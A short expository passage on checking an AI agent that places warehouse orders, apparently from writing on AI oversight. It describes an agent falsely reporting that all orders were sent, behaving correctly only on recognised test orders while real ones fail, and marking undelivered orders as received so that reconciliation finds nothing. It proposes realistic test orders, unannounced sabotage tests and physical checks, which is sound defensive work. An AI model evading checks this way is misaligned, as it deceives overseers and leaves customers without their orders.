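These demands help whether an agent hides a fault by accident or on purpose. A mistaken agent and a deceptive one might both report that all orders had been sent, and either way some would be missing from the warehouse's list. A deceptive agent could also try to recognise the checks and handle them correctly while real orders fail. Test orders should therefore look like real ones, and the agent should not know when sabotage tests will happen.

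Even these precautions fail if the agent can write to both records. An agent with access to the warehouse's system could mark orders that never arrived as received, and reconciliation would find nothing missing. Someone would have to compare the list with the parcels on the shelves, or ask a few customers whether their orders came.
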